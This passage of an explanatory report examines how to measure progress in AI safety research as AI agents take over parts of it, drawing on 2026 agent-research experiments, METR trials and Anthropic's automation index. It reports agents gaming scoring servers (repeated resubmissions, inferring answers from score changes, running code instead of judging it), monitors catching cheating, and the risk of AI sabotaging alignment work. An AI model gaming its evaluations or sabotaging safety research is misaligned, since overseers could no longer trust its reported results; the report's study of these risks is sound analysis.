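The gain could also be smaller than 1.67. In Liang's model, checking time is proportional to the amount of material people have to check. If AI produced twice as much material per package and researchers checked all of it, checking would take 160 weeks instead of 80, and each package would need 200 weeks, the same as before AI. This proportionality is an assumption rather than a finding, and Liang accepts that it can fail where machines do the checking, as with software tests.

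### Human-equivalent weeks

To keep old and new figures comparable, the company might instead report human-equivalent time, the time its researchers would have needed without AI, but the conversion is easy to get wrong. Suppose the company hears that AI makes research three times as fast and counts its latest 200 weeks as 600. Adding the first 400 gives 1,000 weeks, the original budget, so it reports that the programme is 100% complete. In fact it has done about 3.7 packages' worth of work and needs another 760 researcher-weeks.

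The company has made two mistakes. It multiplied all of its time by three, although two-thirds of the 200 weeks went on checking, which is no faster. Only about 67 weeks involved faster work, so the right figure is 67 × 3 + 133, or about 333. It also divided by its old budget, although the programme would have taken 2,000 weeks without AI. Correcting only one of these mistakes still gives too high a percentage:

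| Weeks booked for the latest 200 | Divided by the 1,000-week budget | Divided by 2,000 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100% | 50% |
| 333 | 73% | 37% |

Even the 37% depends on the assumed speed-up. If the company wrongly believed that AI made the work five times as fast, it would record 467 weeks and report 43% without having finished anything more. The profit margin in the national accounts had the same flaw. Patterson describes a milder case: the British national accounts added a fixed quarter of a per cent a year to the output of schools for rising quality, regardless of how much quality actually changed.

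Human-equivalent time is still an input measure, however carefully the company converts AI work into human time, so it also counts work that fails. If AI quickly builds a monitor that misses most sabotage, the company can count all the weeks that people would have needed to build the same monitor.

### When the easy problems go first

Productivity falls if researchers solve the easy problems first. If there is no AI speed-up and each of the eight remaining packages takes 15% more work than the one before, as each doubling did for chips, the next package will take 230 weeks and the last will take 612. All eight will take about 3,160 weeks, bringing the programme's total to 3,560 weeks rather than 2,000.

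The company will look much further along than it is. When it has passed five packages, it will report 50%, but it will have done only a third of the work (1,200 of 3,560 weeks). Its cumulative index will imply a total of about 2,400 weeks. Staff time won't show the slowdown either. If the company keeps the same 16 people, that figure will be the same every half-year while the packages take increasingly long.

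Both changes can happen at once. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, for example because more contributors work in parallel or share what they have learned. With both the AI speed-up and the growing difficulty, the invented company's next four packages would take 138, 159, 183 and 210 weeks. By the fourth, growing difficulty would have cancelled the whole gain from AI. A board that compared only that package with the early ones would see about 200 weeks for each and might conclude that nothing had changed.

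Telling the two effects apart requires holding one of them fixed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) does this in theory by defining frontier hardness, which is how fast productivity falls as AI advances if the help from better AI stays the same. In practice, the company could give an old package to a new team with the latest tools. If the first team took 200 weeks and the new one takes 120, the tools have probably improved, provided the new team has not learned from the first team's answer.

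### Correcting for the change

The company can re-estimate the remaining work as soon as it starts using AI, before the index reflects the change. It divides each package into work that AI speeds up and work that it does not, and adds up the new times. The total is 960 weeks, but this estimate is accurate only if the company is right about the speed-up. If AI makes the 60% of the work it speeds up only 1.5 times as fast, the remaining packages need 1,280 weeks.

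The company should also avoid assuming that a speed-up measured in its other teams applies to safety research. Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, and they recommend that companies track the two separately.

Re-estimating also shows where faster work would help most. If AI did its share ten times as fast instead of three times as fast, the eight packages would need 736 weeks, a saving of 224. Halving the time spent on checking would save 320 weeks.

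An index that covers only the latest period does not require a guess about AI. In the latest 200 weeks the company did 167 weeks' worth of budgeted work, so its recent index is 0.83. It has 633 weeks of budgeted work left, which gives

600 + 633 / 0.83 ≈ 1,360.

This is the right answer, but the recent index is much noisier than the cumulative one. Under the strict rule that a package counts only when it passes, the company might pass one or two packages in 200 weeks, depending on when each test falls. The implied total would be 2,000 weeks with one pass and 1,200 with two. A longer period reduces the noise but includes more of the old record, so smaller packages help here too.

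A recent index also lags when difficulty keeps growing. In the example without AI, the fifth package alone implies a total of about 2,720 weeks. This is closer to the true total of 3,560 than the cumulative estimate is, but still far too low.

Quality-adjusted units account for differences in value between packages. The Office for National Statistics gives the example of a factory that makes one good brick and then two broken ones. The number of bricks has doubled, but output has fallen to zero because nobody would buy the broken ones. For hospitals, statisticians can adjust the number of treatments for how much patients benefit. A safety programme could likewise give no credit for a monitor that fails its test, and more credit for one that catches 95% of sabotage than for one that catches 80%.

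Setting the weights is harder. The Office for National Statistics suggests valuing some preventive services by how much they reduce people's chance of needing another service, multiplied by that service's cost. With the earlier figures, Team A's tool reduced the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 2.2%, so it would be worth 7.8% of the harm such a goal would cause. But nobody has good data on the probability or the harm, and a company could produce almost any weight by changing its assumptions. Adjustments for test results are therefore much safer to publish than adjustments for risk.

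Inputs need adjusting too. The company could run the same audit on the same model every half-year and record how many GPU-hours it takes. That would measure the gain in safety work per GPU-hour, which may differ from the 700-fold gain in training. The company would still need a separate figure for the GPU-hours required to study its newest model.

The simplest remedy is to report inputs beside verified outputs for each period, without combining them into a percentage. Chan and colleagues similarly advise using several measures together, because each has different weaknesses. The invented company could publish this, with partly finished work marked as unverified:

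| | First 400 weeks | Next 200 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-weeks on checking | 160 | 133 |
| Researcher-weeks on other work | 240 | 67 |
| Packages passed | 2 | 1 |
| Unverified work, in packages | 0 | 0.67 |
| Researcher-weeks per package's worth of work | 200 | 120 |

The table shows that research has become faster and that most of the time now goes on checking. The gain in speed is provisional because part of it comes from a package that has not passed its checks. The table should also have rows for GPU-hours and spending, because the extra computing may have cost more than the staff time it saved.

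The comparison works only if a package means the same thing in both periods. The Office for National Statistics suspended its measure of social security administration in 2018 because Universal Credit, a new benefit, was replacing several of the benefits the measure was based on. AI could cause a similar problem if it let the company replace three planned packages with one tool. In that case, the company should keep the three original criteria in its report and show which ones the tool has met.

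## How far AI has changed the productivity of safety research

The previous section assumed that AI makes coding and experiments three times as fast in the invented programme. There is little evidence of how much AI speeds up safety research itself, but in 2026 researchers published three experiments in which AI agents worked on whole research problems. The agents did very well when a computer could score each attempt, and badly when people had to judge whether the result was good research.

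### A research problem with a score

In the experiment that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes, AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future system that is smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give the technical details. The models were small, and the task was to say which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

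(trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher).

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a training method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum, and their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. Computing and model use cost about $18,000.

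The agents got much further than the researchers for roughly the same money. Anthropic paid researchers $150 an hour in a later study, and at that rate two people working seven eight-hour days would cost $16,800, before the cost of their experiments. But the agents started from the researchers' code and were free to invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned old ones.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to the scoring server. Wen and colleagues accept that this made their test data more like practice data. One trick was to train many copies of a model from different random starting points and keep the one that happened to score best. Another was to change a single answer and work out the correct one from whether the score rose. On a coding task, agents ran the code instead of learning to judge it. None of the researchers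 had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it disqualified the cheating it detected.

The methods worked only partly in other settings. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human result. The second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the method Wen and colleagues describe using in this test had recovered only 0.78 on the original task, so the best method may never have been tested this way.

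How much AI raised productivity here depends on what counts as completing the research. The gain was very large if a high score on the original task is enough, but the agents had produced nothing that counts if the research must improve a model that people use.

### Ten known faults

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten faults that models are known to have, such as deception, sycophancy and leaking private information, using three to five public benchmarks for each. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

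The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

(new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if a method makes no progress on any one benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores 0, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give, so agents couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easy benchmarks. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

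The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, the lowest figure, and 96% for reward hacking, the highest. They also beat the untrained model for all ten faults on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is much better evidence than a high score on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two thirds of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

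For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see a score and revise their ideas. That probably mattered a lot. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, and a researcher who saw such a result would normally try to fix the proposal.

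The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and random error moved each score by about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The hidden benchmark shows that the gains were real, but it doesn't remove this advantage from the comparison with people.

Anthropic's summary of the study puts the agents at 85% on deception and the human researchers at 20%, which is the average of six human proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

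AI compares better with humans on cost here than in the earlier experiment. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus chips. A single human proposal, which takes eight hours, costs $1,200. AI has probably made this kind of research several times more productive for faults that already have good benchmarks.

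Another test applied the method to a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours fixing the same ten faults in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, and used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. But the agent was optimising its score on the same automated audit that produced the 65% figure, and the audit covered only those ten faults. The normal procedure has to deal with many others, so the 15,000 figure is weak evidence of how much faster alignment research as a whole could go.

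### Research without a score

Some research questions have no benchmark that an agent could use to measure its progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions, each the central question of a paper that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. The first was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them, which is fairly close to safety research. The second was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

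An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and money for chips for each of two questions. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well, surveying the literature, repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments without help. They also began with ideas similar to those the original authors had tried first. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked, and then wrote papers about the negative results. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

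The projects produced a great deal of activity and two outputs, but no verified output, as the earlier sections use those terms. One of the papers contained a minor finding that might be useful. The agent trained a model on the style of misaligned answers without their harmful content, and the model did not become misaligned more generally.

The experiment has clear weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The experiment also covered only two questions. Beforehand, collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a score of "weak accept" or better. If that was right, two rejections would still happen about half the time (0.7² = 49%). The low scores and the way the agents failed are better evidence than the number of rejections. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, failed in much the same ways when given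 one of the questions.

Other developers have had AI-written papers accepted at conferences, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. When a leading conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted papers.

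Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, as did Kirgis and colleagues, so a weaker model can't explain why one project succeeded and the other failed. The agents and their working arrangements differed, but the most likely reason is that only the successful project had a reliable score. An agent can use such a score to try 150 methods and keep the best. Otherwise it has to judge when a small test is too weak to reject an idea, and the agents in the second study were bad at that.

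### More code and faster work

There is more evidence about how AI affects productivity in ordinary programming than in safety research. The programming evidence can't show how much faster safety research has become, but it is relevant because safety researchers also write code. It also shows that a change in activity doesn't always bring an equal change in output.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the programmers had expected it to cut the time they needed by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

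These results are from early 2025, and AI tools have improved greatly since. In a follow-up that METR reported in early 2026, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, and that range also included no gain. METR had trouble running the study because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks where they expected it to help most. The true gain was therefore probably larger than these estimates.

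The trials suggest that survey answers can be unreliable, because the programmers misjudged even the direction of the effect. METR raised the same concern in its review of an Anthropic risk report, noting that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from staff.

Counting code can overstate productivity gains because people still have to review the code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, so it uses evidence from inside the company. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Some of the extra code therefore has to wait or goes in with less checking.

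### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

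*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages from July and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the bottom. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the levels.

Claude, Anthropic's own model, rated how much of the company's work Claude models do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work and the lack of a standard method. Both copies of Claude could misread the same records in the same way. People outside the company could check this simply by rating a random sample of the 378 categories and publishing how often they disagree with Claude's ratings.

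Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure a speed-up. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time that staff would have needed without AI, which may not be how Anthropic weights its tasks. AI leads 26% of the work, people and AI share 64%, and the other 10% has not changed. The same index then fits very different gains:

| Work that AI leads | Work that people and AI share | Overall speed-up |
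|---|---|---|
| Supervising takes as long as doing it | No faster | 1.00 |
| Supervising takes half as long | No faster | 1.15 |
| Takes no human time at all | No faster | 1.35 |
| Supervising takes half as long | 1.5 times as fast | 1.52 |

These figures measure only staff time. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents did almost everything from a general instruction, so the work would presumably count as AL4 or higher. But both resulting papers were rejects. The index could therefore rise substantially without any increase in verified output.

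The absence of AL5 work doesn't rule out a large speed-up either, as the last row of the table shows. METR similarly thought the argument in Anthropic's risk report missed the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

The 26% figure covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so it can't show whether safety or capabilities research gained more. The company's figures for safety computing, from the same announcement, don't answer this either because they measure the resources used rather than the research produced.

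### Whether safety gains less than capabilities

Many people in the field expect AI to speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because capabilities results are easier to check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this difficulty in checking safety work becomes dangerous when AI agents do most alignment research. That research aims to assess how safe a system is overall, but many of the tasks involved are "fuzzy", meaning that they lack clear criteria for success, and people judge them badly. Even if the agents don't sabotage the work, their mistakes could survive review and add up to a convincing case that a dangerous system is safe. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, AI might greatly increase the output of safety research while making the final assessment less reliable.

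The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to estimate which areas of research AI will first make ten times as fast. It rates five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings meaning easier automation. The ratings combine the author's judgement with that of three AI chatbots. Safety areas averaged 5.21 and capabilities areas 6.45.

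The published ratings make it possible to work out how much each factor contributes to the gap of 1.24:

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk that AI would sabotage the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
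| Data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Labour, rather than computing, limits progress | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |

Feedback is the biggest advantage for capabilities research, but the need for computing cancels nearly all of it. Research on training large models often has to wait for expensive computing, so extra AI researchers would help less there. Doubling the weight of this factor would shrink the gap between capabilities and safety research from 1.24 to about 0.14. The author, who spent about a week on the analysis, warns that the conclusions are sensitive to the weights, as this calculation suggests.

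Scores also varied widely between areas. Testing for dangerous abilities (5.93), AI control (5.78) and interpretability (5.53) scored higher than improving the early stage of training (5.37), which needs enormous amounts of computing power. Alignment theory scored lowest (4.04), because it depends on insight and its progress is hard to judge.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that once AI can do tasks that take a person a week, capabilities researchers will need week-long tests to see whether a new model is better, while a lot of safety research could still use short tasks. The author was willing to defer on this point. But the same delay could affect safety research. Chen and colleagues warn that the harder alignment failures may appear only when models work on their own for days, so each test of a fix would take much longer than the half-hour runs in their study. They therefore think alignment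 could improve more slowly than capabilities.

The best reply to the pessimistic view is that researchers can find ways to score progress on safety problems. Supervising a stronger model got a low rating for feedback on the forum (3.88), yet Anthropic built a version of the problem that agents could work on for 800 hours. The forum author wants safety researchers to build more problems like this, and blind audits with planted flaws would be another way to score progress. But a score is useful only to the extent that it reflects the real problem. The April methods did not clearly help a production model, and Chen and colleagues point out that agents can't work on a fault that nobody has noticed or built a benchmark for.

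Progress on problems that have clear scores can also make the whole programme look faster than it is. Suppose four of the invented company's eight remaining packages have clear scores and AI makes them three times as fast, but it doesn't speed up the other four. Each scored package then takes 67 researcher-weeks instead of 200, while each of the others still takes 200. If the company does the scored packages first, it will finish them in 267 researcher-weeks and might expect the rest to take another 267, when they will take 800. Over all eight packages, the gain is a factor of 1.5.

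AI might also help with the checking. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with the ideas would have. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance through fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

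A weak checker can make research look more productive. Suppose a company's agents produce 100 results, of which 70 are sound. Human reviewers accept all the sound ones and catch 24 of the 30 bad ones, so 76 results pass. AI reviewers are much faster but catch only 15 of the bad ones, so 85 pass. With AI reviewers, the company reports 12% more verified results, but the number of sound ones is still 70, and the share of accepted results that are wrong has risen from 8% to 18%. Before relying on AI reviewers, the company would need to measure how many errors they miss, which it could do by slipping in results that contain known mistakes.

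On present evidence, AI greatly speeds up the measurable parts of safety research, perhaps as much as it speeds up similar capabilities work. It probably helps much less with the parts that people find hard to judge, such as supervising systems smarter than people. Nobody has measured both kinds of research in the same way, so there is no reliable figure for the difference.

### Measuring whether safety keeps pace

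Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of automated AI research. They recommend three for comparing progress in automating safety and capabilities work: AI's scores on research tasks, trials that compare teams with and without AI, and staff surveys. Headcount by team and a record of defects in AI-made work would also help. They rate how feasible each measure is rather than giving a price:

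| Measure | What it would show | Feasibility | What a company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Whether AI improves as fast at safety tasks as at capabilities tasks | High | New tests, computing and engineers' time |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | How much AI really helps on each kind of task | Moderate | Skilled volunteers, fixed rules for using AI and matched tasks |
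| Staff surveys | Whether safety teams report smaller gains than other teams | High | Regular questions and enough replies |
| Researchers in each team | Whether safety teams grow or shrink relative to others | Moderate to high | Existing staff records |
| Defects in AI-made work | Whether faster work is still sound | Low to moderate | Labels for AI-made work and a way to track later errors |

Test scores are easy to collect once the tests exist, but most current tests are about software. Chan and colleagues want more tests that resemble safety research, such as interpretability or attacking models to find weaknesses. Even good scores would show only what AI can do alone on well-defined tasks. Surveys are the easiest way to compare teams, but METR's trial shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed. If safety researchers and other staff overestimate by different amounts, a survey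 could even be wrong about which group gained more from AI.

A trial would give the clearest answer about speed, but comparing two teams takes far more tasks than measuring one. Suppose the invented company wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, and about two thirds of its tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one. To detect that AI makes its safety team 1.67 times as fast, it needs about 80 tasks, half with AI and half without. To detect that AI makes the safety team only 1.3 times as fast but the capabilities team 1.67 times as fast, it needs about 1,300 tasks, more than five times as many as in METR's first trial. At a day per task, those would take 260 researcher-weeks, over a quarter of the safety programme's original budget. Pairing similar tasks would reduce the number needed, but a small company would probably still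 have to pool its data with others.

Of these measures, only the record of defects would directly show whether faster research is still correct. The company would take a random sample of code and analyses, note how much AI contributed to each piece and what review it received, and record any errors found later. This is fairly straightforward for code. For a research paper, people can disagree about what counts as a defect, and an error may be found only years after publication. Current methods may also be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones. A low defect rate in the first few months would therefore be weak evidence that the research is sound, especially for the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.
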